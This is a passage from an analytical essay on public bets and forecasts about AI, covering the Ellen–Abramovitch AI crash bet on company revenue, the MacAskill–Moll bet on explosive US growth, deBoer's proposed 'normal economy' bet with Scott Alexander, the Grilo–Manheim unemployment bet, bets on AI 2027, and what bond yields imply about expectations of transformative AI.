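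Forecasters initially agreed with that reader. In January 2025, those answering the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. If we treat 91% as his own probability, he will outscore them by about 2.4 bits if he wins, and they will outscore him by about 3.2 bits if he loses. Either gap would be far larger than the one the Olympiad produced.

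### Clear tests and broad claims

Barnett chose benchmarks partly because he thought people who expected a fast takeoff and people who expected a slow one would both expect AI to do well on them before AGI arrived. That made the bet easier for either group to accept, but it also meant the result couldn't show which group was right.

Benchmarks also tend to test the kinds of work that AI learns most easily. In January 2026, Cotra gave AI an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at that year's Olympiad, and the same chance of being able to organize a birthday party for about 20 guests. By August, several systems had perfect Olympiad scores, but she couldn't tell whether any AI could manage the party from start to finish. She was sure that none could plan a wedding for 100 people. Cotra had picked her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and she thinks this also made them easier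 for AI.

An Olympiad medal is much weaker evidence of general competence in an AI than in a person, because a person who can solve Olympiad problems can usually also send invitations and order a cake. Narayanan says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the public often takes rising benchmark scores to mean that AI agents are about to take everyone's job. His team at Princeton tries to measure the other things that matter when people put an agent to work.

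Even a physical test can fail to measure what AI can do. One reader of Barnett and Besiroglu's offer imagined a huge machine of vibrating trays, rubber cones and foam padding that could put away dishes without understanding anything about kitchens. The same reader pointed out that AI might also become good enough to do the job, but the milestone would stay unmet because the people able to build the robot were busy with something else.

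Marcus and Brundage's terms avoid both problems, since their judges can consider how general a system is and can credit an ability that nobody has demonstrated. However, these terms leave much more room for dispute. Anyone can check whether 35 points earned a gold medal in 2025, but two fair-minded panels could disagree about whether the same AI-written novel deserved a Pulitzer.

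## Bets on AI company revenue and a market crash

Company accounts leave less room for dispute than novels do, but anyone betting on an AI crash still has to decide which figures would count as one, since two people who both expect a crash may mean different things by the word.

### Ellen's first offer

On 8 April 2025, Remmelt Ellen offered a one-year bet on the Effective Altruism Forum. If the AI market crashed, the other bettor would pay him $25,000, and if it didn't, he would pay $3,125. He described these as 1:7 odds, which imply a 12.5% chance of a crash. But $3,125 is an eighth of $25,000, so the odds were 1:8, which imply an 11.1% chance.

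Ellen's own guess was 40%, though he said he would lower it once the bet had precise criteria. At 40%, his expected gain would have been

0.4 × $25,000 − 0.6 × $3,125 = $8,125.

One reader commented on the LessWrong version of the offer, *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds*, that such odds sounded optimistic about AI. The reader argued that tariffs and the risk of recession alone put the chance of a general crash above one in seven. Another replied that a bettor should look for the best odds anyone will accept, and Ellen agreed that he was doing this. He wanted to win money for organisers who could push for restrictions on AI companies while a crash had weakened them.

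He had not yet defined a crash. He wondered whether to define it as a 40% fall in venture capital for AI startups, a 30% fall in subscriptions to language models, or data center companies failing to pay their debts, or to let readers decide by majority vote. One reader advised him to withdraw the offer because he had named odds for an event he couldn't define.

Another reader suggested comparing AI spending with spending in other industries, so that a general recession would not count. Ellen declined because he thought weakened AI companies would be easier to restrict, whatever the cause. He would still have preferred a crash confined to AI, since a recession would also make it harder to fund organisers. He was betting on an opportunity for his campaign more than on a theory of AI economics, and the reader accepted that the suggestion had missed the point.

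### The bet with Abramovitch

Marcus Abramovitch thought Ellen was wrong and offered to help turn the idea into a bet. Both men expected more gradual progress than *AI 2027* describes, but only Ellen expected a crash. They kept Abramovitch's stake at $25,000, raised Ellen's to $5,000 and extended the deadline to the end of 2026. Ellen wins if at least two of these three things happen:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
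- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data center revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter from the third quarter of 2025 to the fourth quarter of 2026.

They agreed to use Nvidia's own reports, and public statements or credible reporting for the other two companies. The implied probability is 16.7% ($5,000/$30,000).

| Bettor and estimated chance of a crash | Calculation | Expected gain |
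|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch, 4% | 0.96 × $5,000 − 0.04 × $25,000 | +$3,800 |
| Ellen, 25% | 0.25 × $25,000 − 0.75 × $5,000 | +$2,500 |
| Ellen's later estimate, one in eight | 0.125 × $25,000 − 0.875 × $5,000 | −$1,250 |

With estimates of 25% and 4% for the chance of a crash, both men could expect to gain. After Ellen lowered his estimate to 12.5%, he could expect to lose money on the bet. It may still have suited his purpose, because he wanted to spend the money just after a crash. If a dollar were worth twice as much to him then, he would break even at about a 9% chance of a crash.

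### How far revenue was from the thresholds

None of the three companies came close to its threshold.

| Company | Threshold | Reported revenue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1.6 billion a year | $13.07 billion in 2025, about $22 billion in the first nine months of 2026 |
| Anthropic | $400 million a year | $4.6 billion in 2025, about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 |
| Nvidia (data centers) | $8.5 billion a quarter | $51.2 billion in the quarter to October 2025, $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026 |

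OpenAI's figure for 2025 comes from leaked audited accounts described in RTTNews' *OpenAI Revenue Surges To $13 Bln, But Losses Continue To Mount*. The nine-month figure follows from ANI's *OpenAI continues to report heavy losses as revenue rises*, which puts third-quarter revenue at $10 billion and growth at about 50% in the third quarter and 18% in the second. FutureSearch's *Anthropic Revenue, ARR and Valuation Forecast, 2026 to 2027* (2026) takes Anthropic's figures mostly from the company's prospectus. The data center figures for 2025 and 2026 are Nvidia's own.

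Ellen lost any chance of winning almost a year before the deadline. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was earning nearly $2 billion a month, so it would have passed its $1.6 billion threshold for 2026 before the end of January. Anthropic was earning about $750 million a month and would have passed its $400 million threshold even sooner. Ellen needed two criteria to win, and after that only the Nvidia one could still be met.

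The bet formally ends on 31 December 2026, but Abramovitch will win the $5,000 whatever the remaining reports show. OpenAI and Anthropic still have to report their full-year revenue, and Nvidia its current quarter, which ends in January 2027. According to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026), Nvidia expects total revenue of about $130 billion for that quarter. The terms could mean calendar quarters or Nvidia's fiscal quarters, which have different year numbers. The result is the same either way, because even in the autumn of 2024, the earliest quarter that could count, Nvidia's data center revenue was about $31 billion.

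The thresholds were hard to reach from the start. OpenAI had earned $3.7 billion in 2024, so its revenue had to fall by 57%. Anthropic's revenue had to fall to about half its rate at the end of 2024, and Nvidia's data center revenue had to fall by more than 70% from its level in autumn 2024. Because the thresholds were fixed in dollars, they became harder to reach as the companies grew. If OpenAI's sales had halved at the start of 2026 and stayed at that level, most people would have called it a crash, but the company would still have earned nearly $12 billion that year, over seven times the threshold.

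The result therefore says little about which man is the better forecaster. By the scoring that Christiano proposed for the Olympiad bet, Abramovitch's 4% beats Ellen's 25% by

log₂(0.96/0.75) ≈ 0.36 bits.

Someone who trusted Abramovitch and Ellen equally before should now give Abramovitch about 1.3 times as much weight as Ellen. The ratio is only 1.1 if we use Ellen's later estimate.

### Investment and revenue

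The criteria also didn't match what Ellen mainly expected, which was that investors would pull back while customers largely kept their subscriptions. In *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* (August 2024), he gave at least an 80% chance that AI investment and the share prices of AI companies would both fall greatly at some point in the next five years. In his first offer, he had counted a fall in either investment or customer spending as a crash. Under the final terms, a fall in investment would help him only if it quickly destroyed most of the companies' sales.

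The Nvidia criterion came closest to measuring investment, because much of the money companies spend on building data centers becomes Nvidia's revenue. But even if every data center builder had stopped buying chips, Ellen would still have needed OpenAI or Anthropic to lose most of its revenue to win.

The two men considered three measures of investment but used none of them. One was the total value of venture capital deals. That total depends on which companies a database classifies as AI, and a single very large funding round can hide a fall in all the others.

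Anthropic's valuation was another candidate. A private company gets a new price only when it sells shares, so it can avoid a lower valuation by waiting. A stock market listing removes that problem, but the value still depends on which shares one counts.

They also discussed the share of startups working on AI at Y Combinator, a program that funds and trains new companies. If Y Combinator halved its intake and 90% of the remaining startups worked on AI, the share would stay high and the measure would miss the crash. The share also reflects what founders and one investor find promising, not how much money goes into data centers.

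In November 2026, a bet on Anthropic's valuation and a bet on the money it raised could have had different winners. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), prospective buyers had valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October, then at $1.4–1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and at $1.2–1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% in a day. The listing still raised more money than any before it. The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* adds that Nvidia, Google and other large companies invested a further $26 billion alongside the listing.

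Abramovitch's win is good evidence that customers would not abandon AI within about 20 months. But it is not evidence for gradual progress over the *AI 2027* scenario, because revenue also keeps growing in that scenario, so someone who believed it would have taken Abramovitch's side.

It also doesn't refute Ellen's five-year forecast, which runs until August 2029. If the monthly risk were constant, an 80% chance of a large fall in investment over five years would mean a 42% chance in any 20 months. No such fall has happened so far, but at the same monthly risk, the chance of one in the remaining 32 months would still be 58%. The lack of a fall so far should make Ellen somewhat less sure that the monthly risk is so high.

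### Defining a crash

Traders on play-money prediction markets have had similar trouble defining a crash in share prices. In *Will the AI bubble pop by X date*, the market's creator, dfish, at first counted a 20% fall as a pop. A trader objected that this would only return prices to their level of three months earlier. After some bargaining, dfish settled on 35% within ten trading days. Another trader still thought that was too little, pointing out that the Nasdaq fell by half in 2000 and took about 15 years to recover fully. The time limit matters as much as the size of the fall. An index of chip makers lost 43% between June and late November 2026, more than dfish required, but the fall was spread over five months.

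Some markets leave part of the decision to journalists. *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028* resolves to yes only if three AI stocks stay at least 30% below their peaks for three months, or venture funding and valuations fall for two quarters. Three major financial news outlets must also call it an AI crash or something equivalent. One trader worried that newspapers might declare a bubble over after a brief scare, such as the one the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap model caused among investors in early 2025. *AI bubble pops in 2026* excludes crashes with other causes, such as a war or a monetary shock, unless the media tie them to AI. Ellen would have counted those crashes, so he could have lost on this market even if he was right by his own definition.

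In *Invitation for bets*, Yarrow Bouchard, who had objected to forecasts based only on revenue trends, offers to bet $20 for charity that by 1 January 2034 the New York Times, Wall Street Journal, Financial Times and Bloomberg will all have reported as news that the AI bubble has popped. Bouchard relies on press reports alone, arguing that numerical criteria may turn out to measure the wrong thing, whereas four news outlets are unlikely to agree on a crash that didn't happen.

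This is a fair criticism of the terms that Abramovitch and Ellen chose. But requiring newspapers to be unanimous only prevents Bouchard from winning when he is wrong. If AI investment fell by half over three years, one newspaper might call it a correction or a slowdown, and Bouchard would lose despite being largely right.

### Bouchard's bet on Anthropic's revenue

Bouchard also offered to bet that Anthropic's annualized revenue would be below $200 billion on 1 June 2027, with the loser giving $20 to a charity of the winner's choice. In spring 2026, that revenue was about $30 billion, 300 times its level three years earlier. It had grown about 6.7x a year, and another year at that rate would bring it to $200 billion.

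A forum user named Josh accepted, but wanted revenue of $50 billion in the second quarter of 2027 to count as well, because he expected Anthropic to be a public company by then and to report quarterly revenue. He put the chance of passing the threshold at 60–70%. Bouchard wanted to check the arithmetic first, and on 20 July 2026 reported that the two were still discussing details by email and had finalized nothing.

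Josh's change was sensible because if Anthropic stops publishing its annualized revenue, there will be no figure to settle the bet under its original terms. FutureSearch notes that Anthropic's prospectus defines annualized revenue but leaves the figure for 31 October blank.

Anthropic's revenue has to grow by about 43% a quarter to rise from $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 to $50 billion in the second quarter of 2027. It grew slightly faster than that in the third quarter, so Josh would win narrowly if the pace continued. FutureSearch, which sells forecasting software, expects much slower growth. Its median forecast for May 2027 is $128 billion of annualized revenue, and its 90th percentile is $188 billion. It therefore puts the chance of reaching $200 billion, equivalent to $50 billion a quarter, at less than 10%. If Anthropic falls short, FutureSearch's forecast will score about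 1.4 bits better than Josh's, roughly four times Abramovitch's lead over Ellen.

Bouchard also offered to bet that Anthropic's annualized revenue would not reach $125 billion by the end of 2026. Investors now expect about $74 billion, so anyone who had accepted would probably lose.

### Criteria for an investment crash

The following hypothetical bet terms would test Ellen's main prediction more directly. An event would count as a crash only if it met at least two of the three conditions.

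| Measure | Illustrative condition | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta | At least 30% lower than a year earlier, for two quarters in a row | 84% higher than a year earlier |
| Nvidia's data center revenue | At least 40% below its highest earlier quarter, for two quarters in a row | At a record, so the condition would now require less than $65 billion |
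| New money raised by AI companies, according to one named database | Down by at least half from one four-quarter period to the next | Anthropic alone raised over $100 billion in November |

Percentage thresholds rise as the industry grows, unlike the dollar figures in the real bet. The fundraising total should include loans and stock market listings, because AI companies no longer depend mainly on venture capital. It should also leave out the largest deal in each period. Otherwise, Anthropic's listing could make the following year look like a crash even if every other company raised as much as before. Capital expenditure and Nvidia's sales overlap because the four companies buy many of Nvidia's chips. Bettors who wanted broader evidence could therefore require all three conditions.

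The bettors would also need a separate question to check whether customers stayed while investors left. They could ask, for example, whether the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by more than 10% over the same period. If investment crashed, Ellen would be right about the crash, but he would be right about the customers only if revenue hadn't fallen by that much.

Ellen would have lost on these terms too if the deadline had been the end of 2026. Capital expenditure and chip sales were still rising in the autumn, and two quarters of decline can no longer fit into the year. A deadline of August 2029 would match the forecast he made in 2024.

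## Bets on economic growth and employment

The bets on revenue and chip sales concern a handful of companies. Bets on how AI affects the rest of the economy have to use national figures for output and jobs. In an unusually large one, made in August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 that US output per person would rise at least 15% within a year at some point before 2034. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it wouldn't.

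### The August 2026 growth bet

On 14 August, Moll used the social network X to propose the bet, and the five agreed on terms within two days. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, there are three separate bets at 4 to 1. MacAskill is betting $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, while Albanie and Cohen are each betting $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho. If MacAskill wins, Moll will give the $40,000 to a charity that works on AI safety or other threats to humanity's survival. The other winners will receive cash.

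The test compares each quarter with the highest output per person in any quarter at least a year earlier. If y(q) is output per person in quarter q, after inflation, the believers in fast growth need one quarter Q, no later than the last of 2033, in which

y(Q) ≥ 1.15 × (the highest y(q) for any q up to Q − 4).

Moll used the previous peak to exclude recoveries from recessions. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 and returned to 100 a year later, it would have grown by 17.6% without the country becoming richer than it was before the fall. The rule can also delay a win that the believers would deserve. If output rose from 85 to 110 within a year, it would have grown by 29% but would be only 10% above the old peak.

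The one-year gap matters too, because news reports usually give US growth as an annual rate, which is how much the economy would grow if one quarter's pace lasted all year. On that basis, a single quarter of 3.6% growth would count as 15%.

MacAskill added the rule that only humans count as people. If a future government included AI systems in the population, a tenfold rise in both output and population would leave output per person unchanged.

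The bet uses inflation-adjusted output, so inflation alone can't produce a win. The stakes also rise with consumer prices. If prices rose 3% a year, MacAskill would owe about $12,500 in early 2034 for his $10,000 stake. Without indexing, the $10,000 would by then have lost about a fifth of its purchasing power. Indexing doesn't account for a winner needing the money less in a far richer economy.

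The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which publishes the output figures, revises them several times. The bet ends as soon as any release shows a qualifying quarter, and later revisions can't reopen it. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the agency's third estimate of that quarter, so that a tiny correction doesn't decide the bet. These rules seem to favor the believers slightly. They would keep their winnings if the agency reported 16% and later cut the figure to 13%, and they would apparently also win if it reported 14% and raised the figure to 16% before the bet ended.

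Nobody has put any money aside, since locking up $200,000 for seven years would probably cost Ho more in lost returns than the $50,000 he could win. Under the terms, the bet is an honor commitment, so whoever wins has to trust the loser to pay.

### How fast is 15%?

An economy growing by 15% a year doubles in

ln 2 / ln 1.15 ≈ 5.0 years.

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires output to double in four years, which takes growth of almost 19% a year. MacAskill's side needs only one year of 15% growth, so it could win even if growth were too slow to pass that test. But 15% is more than six times the recent US growth rate.

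Other public bets on growth run for longer. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan describes a bet between Ted Sanders and Matthew Barnett. Barnett bet against short timelines in 2022, but here he is betting on fast growth. Caplan wrote that he was ready to bet against Barnett on the same theme, even though he expected to lose his existing AI bet with him.

| Believer and doubter | What the believer needs | Yearly growth | Deadline |
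|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen against Moll and Ho | US output per person 15% above its previous peak | 15% for one year | End of 2033 |
| Barnett against Sanders | World output, or energy use, more than 30% above its previous yearly peak | 30% for one year | January 2043 |
| Karnofsky against Caplan | World output at four times its 2024 level, or at half | 7.2% for 20 years | End of 2044 |

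Karnofsky believes his side of the bet with Caplan would have lost in every earlier 20-year period of human history, even though the growth it requires looks mild as a yearly average. If world output grew 3% a year until 2040, it would then have to grow about 26% a year for four years to reach his threshold.

### What economists expect

The odds in the August bet imply a 20% chance of a year of 15% growth, though the bettors' own estimates may be quite different. Economists' forecasts are much lower. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast growth under three scenarios for AI. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, including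 research, legal work and housework.

| Group | Growth per year, 2025–29 | If AI progress is rapid, 2025–29 | If AI progress is rapid, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

These are medians of five-year averages, so they can't tell us directly how likely a single extreme year is. But one year of 15% growth and four of 2.5% average out at

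(1.15 × 1.025⁴)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 4.9%.

Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts and found only a 10% chance of average growth above 4.6% before 2030. The economists therefore gave even one such year by then less than about a 10% chance. But MacAskill's side has four more years, and the survey closed in February 2026, months before METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up. Some of the AI specialists also forecast growth well above 10%.

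The forecasts for the rapid scenario are surprisingly low. Timing partly explains this for 2025–29, since AI would reach the described abilities only by the end of 2030. It doesn't explain the last column. The median economist, imagining AI that surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, still expected growth of only 3.5% some 15 to 20 years later, below the 4.06% the US averaged from 1951 to 1973.

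The economists' most common reason was that technologies spread slowly, and many cited electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and an aging population. Some thought rapid progress could itself harm growth by driving many people out of work or causing unrest.

Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run growth was mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how quickly it would arrive. So Moll could accept MacAskill's view of AI and still take the other side of the August bet. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, that forecasters mostly share the same economic logic and disagree about whether transformative AI is coming.

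Official forecasters expect even less. Of the nine forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected from banks, government agencies and others, eight put US growth at 1.9–2.1% a year to 2029, and the ninth, from the White House budget office, put it at 2.8%. Academic estimates vary much more. According to the review by Karger and colleagues, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI becomes able to broadly replace human labor.

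Marginal Revolution sided with Moll. If Moll and Ho win, forecasters who agreed with them will gain little in reputation. Someone who gave a year of 15% growth a 2% chance will outscore someone who gave it 20% by 0.3 bits. If MacAskill's side wins, the one who said 20% will be ahead by 3.3 bits.

### Growth and jobs so far

The US economy was far from all of these thresholds at the start of 2026. Output had grown an average of 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025. Labor productivity, or output per hour of work, grew 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its 1.4% average over the previous decade, according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026). One year of faster growth is weak evidence of a new trend.

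US unemployment rose to 4.6% in November 2025, the highest rate since September 2021, according to Good Judgment Open's *What will be the US civilian unemployment rate (U3) for September 2026?* (2025). The participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, fell from 62.6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Economists had expected a small decline anyway because the population is aging.

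Researchers disagree about whether AI has already reduced employment. Karger and colleagues describe an American study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. A Danish study found similar declines among young workers, but the declines were not closely linked to firms' adoption of AI. A third study found that the overall mix of occupations had hardly changed. If AI is affecting employment, the effect is still too small or too concentrated to stand out in national totals.

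### DeBoer's offer to Scott Alexander

In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that AI would not meaningfully disrupt the economy within three years. DeBoer thinks AI will eliminate some jobs but leave ordinary life much as it is. He listed 17 conditions for a normal economy and would win only if all of them held on 14 February 2029.

The table below lists the main conditions in Manifold's play-money market *Will the US economy still be "normal"* and the odds traders gave each.

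| Condition | Traders' odds |
|---|---|
| No occupational category in the official statistics loses half its jobs | 71% |
| Labor productivity grows by no more than 8% in any year, or 20% over the three years | 78% |
| Combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers falls by no more than 45% | 85% |
| Inflation-adjusted GDP stays between 30% below and 35% above its starting level | 86% |
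| At least 68% of people aged 25–54 have a job or are looking for one | 87% |
| The S&P 500 share index stays between 60% below and 225% above its starting level | 87% |
| Employment in professional and business services falls by no more than 35% | 87% |
| Unemployment is at most 18% | 89% |

The other nine conditions concern inflation, profits, wages, inequality and the weight of the five largest companies in the stock market.

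Many of the limits are very wide. GDP growth of 35% in three years means 10.5% a year, so output could grow four times as fast as now without deBoer losing the bet. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Most of that range is below 18%, so deBoer could meet his unemployment condition even if Amodei is right. The productivity condition is much tighter, since 20% over three years is only about 6.3% a year. A year of 15% growth in output per person would almost certainly break it.

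In a comment on Kling's *AI and the Economy*, deBoer explained that he set the limits so far out because he had found it hard to choose ones that an ordinary catastrophe wouldn't cross. US unemployment had reached about 15% only a few years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI.

### The effect of requiring all 17

Even very likely conditions become a risky bet when all of them have to hold. If each of the 17 had a 97% chance and they were independent, the chance that all would hold is

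0.97¹⁷ ≈ 60%.

At 99% each it would be 84%, and at 90% each only 17%.

In February, traders on Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* gave deBoer a 61% chance. Multiplying the probabilities of the 17 separate conditions gives only 8%. The two figures can be consistent because the conditions are far from independent. A depression would make several of them fail together, and three calm years would leave nearly all of them intact. The chance that all of them hold can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, which was 71%. Traders were therefore betting as though most of the risk to the conditions came from the same few scenarios.

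The separate odds are probably too low as well. A trader who is certain that the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, will stay below 0.60 can buy at 92% and earn less than 9% over three years. Few people make that trade, so the price stays at 92%. One trader put the chance of failure below one in a thousand for every condition except the one on occupational categories. If that condition has a 71% chance of holding and the other 16 have a 99.9% chance each, deBoer's overall chance is 70%.

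The outcome may depend on one badly worded condition. Official employment statistics include a few broad groups, such as healthcare support, and hundreds of narrow occupations. Traders couldn't agree which of these deBoer meant by "category". If he meant the narrow ones, he could lose the bet if AI translation halved the number of interpreters and translators. The economist Arnold Kling gave a similar example of a tiny category that shrinks from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. DeBoer would then lose in an economy that almost everyone would call normal, even though he could win in one where GDP had grown by a third.

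### Alexander's response

Alexander preferred a ten-year bet, according to TBPN Digest, and the two had not agreed on terms when deBoer gave an interview on 18 February. DeBoer accused AI's promoters of making extravagant predictions and then extending the deadlines when challenged.

This is a fair complaint about anyone who predicts mass unemployment within a couple of years, but it is less fair to Alexander. *My AI Opinions* (Alexander, 2026) put the chance of AGI, defined as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, at 25% by 2027 and 50% by 2034. A straight line between these figures gives roughly 30% by early 2029. For deBoer to lose, the economy would also have to react before the deadline. Someone with these views should expect deBoer to win a three-year bet and could reasonably expect him to lose a ten-year one.

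If both men had staked $5,000 and traders were right to give deBoer a 61% chance of winning, Alexander could have expected to lose about $1,100, so refusing such a bet doesn't show insincerity. Kling also gave deBoer about a 60% chance over three years, leaving aside the occupational condition, but thought many or all of deBoer's limits would be breached within six to eight years. A ten-year bet would test the actual disagreement between deBoer and Alexander, but the result wouldn't be known until 2036.

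### The Grilo–Manheim unemployment bet

On 19 May 2025, Vasco Grilo, who had already bet Greg Colbourn that humanity would survive, made a bet on US unemployment with the superforecaster David Manheim (Grilo, 2025, *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate*). If the monthly unemployment rate averages more than 8% in 2027, Grilo will give $2,000 to an organization of Manheim's choice. Otherwise, Manheim will give $1,000 to one of Grilo's choice. The donation is due in January 2028.

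Manheim needs a one-in-three chance of winning to break even. To win, he needs unemployment to be high for most of the year, not just at the end. If the rate rose steadily from 5% in January 2027 to 11% in December, the average would be exactly 8% and Grilo would win. The median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expected only about 6% of the labor force to be out of work in 2030, even if AI progress is rapid.

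A win for Manheim wouldn't show that AI had caused the unemployment. He expected AI to displace workers, but he was also pessimistic about US economic policy and thought a recession increasingly likely. He reasoned that people would probably lose jobs to AI if AI companies kept doing well, and that the stock market would probably crash if those companies did badly, which could also raise unemployment.

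Manheim also called the bet close to fair by his own estimate. He made it mostly to put his pessimism on record, and because the money would be worth more to him in a bad economy. One reader, Dan Keys, objected that people should bet when they think they have a large advantage. Otherwise the odds give outsiders only a rough guide to what the bettors believe. This seems right, though here the explanations in the comments were more informative than the stakes.

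Thomas Kwa, the METR researcher, would have taken Grilo's side. He argued that unemployment would exceed 8% only if AI replaced people faster than they could find other work in an economy that AI was also expanding. He also argued that robots wouldn't be good enough by 2027 to take over physical jobs, and that AI companies could afford to keep their own staff. He thought 2029 could be different, but he declined Grilo's offer of a bet on that year at the same 2-to-1 odds because he had no strong view.

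The unemployment rate can also miss job losses, because it counts only people who are looking for work. The US labor force is about 167 million people, and at 4.6% unemployment about 7.7 million of them have no job. The table shows what would happen if another 6 million lost their jobs.

| What the 6 million do | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|
| All look for new jobs | 8.2% |
| Half look, half give up | 6.5% |
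| All give up | 4.8% |

Manheim would win only in the first case, although the same number of people lose their jobs in all three. The labor force participation rate would show the difference between the cases. The economists in the survey expect that rate to fall to 55% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall to AI, or around 10 million lost jobs.

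Grilo and Manheim didn't settle in advance what would happen if the government stopped publishing unemployment figures or changed how it calculated them. When a reader raised this, Manheim suggested using an arbiter or calling off the bet. Grilo wanted to use the published rate by default, but agreed to Manheim's approach if they both thought the figures had changed significantly.

### Bets on *AI 2027*

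AI Futures Project invited bets when it published *AI 2027*. Its *About Us* page also offered $100 for each error readers found, at least $250 for changing the team's mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. A few weeks later, Kokotajlo and colleagues said that many people had offered bets and that the team had officially confirmed two.

In the first bet, Diego Basch wagered $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. The technology executive Guillermo Rauch will judge the result. The team's forecasts in late 2026 imply that it expects to win comfortably.

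Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than "What 2026 Looks Like", a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. If *AI 2027* has been at least as accurate by April 2028, Kulveit pays the *AI 2027* team $800. Otherwise, the team pays him $100. The judges will come from a group that includes the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and the three best AI systems at the time. The post announcing the bet called the terms a gift to Kulveit, although the team needs only an 11% chance of winning to break even.

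Neither bet is about growth or jobs. The team worried that most of the offers depended on whether AI would rapidly improve itself in 2027–28, and it wanted bets that didn't depend entirely on that. A bet on growth could have been one, since AI might improve itself very quickly without affecting the economy much by the deadline.

### What GDP can miss

Suppose that AI becomes better than the best human researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project now expects, and that businesses are slow to change how they work. US growth could rise to 6% in 2030 and 12% in 2033. MacAskill's side would then lose the bet, even if AI had advanced as the short-timeline forecasters predicted.

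GDP would also miss some of the early gains. When an AI company uses a better model for its own research, national accountants mostly value that research at cost, not at what it might eventually be worth. So a breakthrough that took a week of computing time adds little to measured output until somebody sells a product based on it.

Even big improvements in one industry have a limited effect on total growth. The next table shows how fast output per person would have to grow in the part of the economy that AI transforms for total growth to reach 15% a year, if the rest grows 2% a year.

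| Share of the economy that AI transforms | Growth needed there in one year |
|---|---|
| 10% | 132% |
| 25% | 54% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 100% | 15% |

Falling prices strengthen the bottleneck argument, because the official series weights each product by what people spend on it. For 15% growth, AI would probably have to speed up construction, manufacturing and health care as well as office work.

Statisticians may also have trouble measuring services that change form. If a client who used to pay a lawyer $1,000 for a contract gets an equally good one from an AI for $1, spending falls by $999. An agency that treats the two contracts as the same service will record a fall in price and no change in output. If it treats the AI's contract as a different, cheaper product, it will record a fall in output. Because the August bet relies on official figures, MacAskill's side bears most of the risk that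 those figures understate output.

A simple example shows how little a win for Moll and Ho might reveal about AI itself. Suppose an observer gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to do most expert mental work by 2031. If it can, the observer gives a one-in-three chance of a 15% year by the end of 2033, and if it can't, no chance. Together these give the bet's implied probability of 20%. If no such year occurs, the observer's estimate that AI reached that ability should fall to

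(0.6 × 2/3) / (0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4) = 50%.

By then people could answer that question without GDP, by looking at what AI systems were doing. The same result would lower the observer's estimate of explosive growth by 2033 from 20% to zero. A win for MacAskill's side would be much stronger evidence about AI, since it is hard to think of anything else that could make the United States 15% richer than it has ever been within a single year.

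## What stock, bond and prediction markets imply

The largest of the personal bets on AI has $300,000 at stake, and five people agreed on its odds. Investors trade trillions of dollars of stocks and bonds, and anyone who thinks a price is wrong can try to profit. If many investors expected AI to transform the economy soon, some prices should already reflect it. But every price also depends on things unrelated to AI.

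### Why advanced AI might raise interest rates

A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it today and holds it until it is repaid. The real yield is that return after inflation. It is easy to observe in the United States because the government sells bonds (TIPS) whose payments rise with consumer prices.

In early 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that real yields were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. People have little reason to save today if they expect to be either much richer or dead in ten years. When people save less, borrowers have to offer more interest to attract lenders, so yields should rise whether investors expect AI to go well or badly.

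The standard formula is

r = ρ + σg,

where r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth rate. The term ρ measures impatience, including the chance of dying, and σ measures how much people dislike having more to spend in some years than in others. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. At the end of 2022, the real yield on 30-year US bonds was 1.6%.

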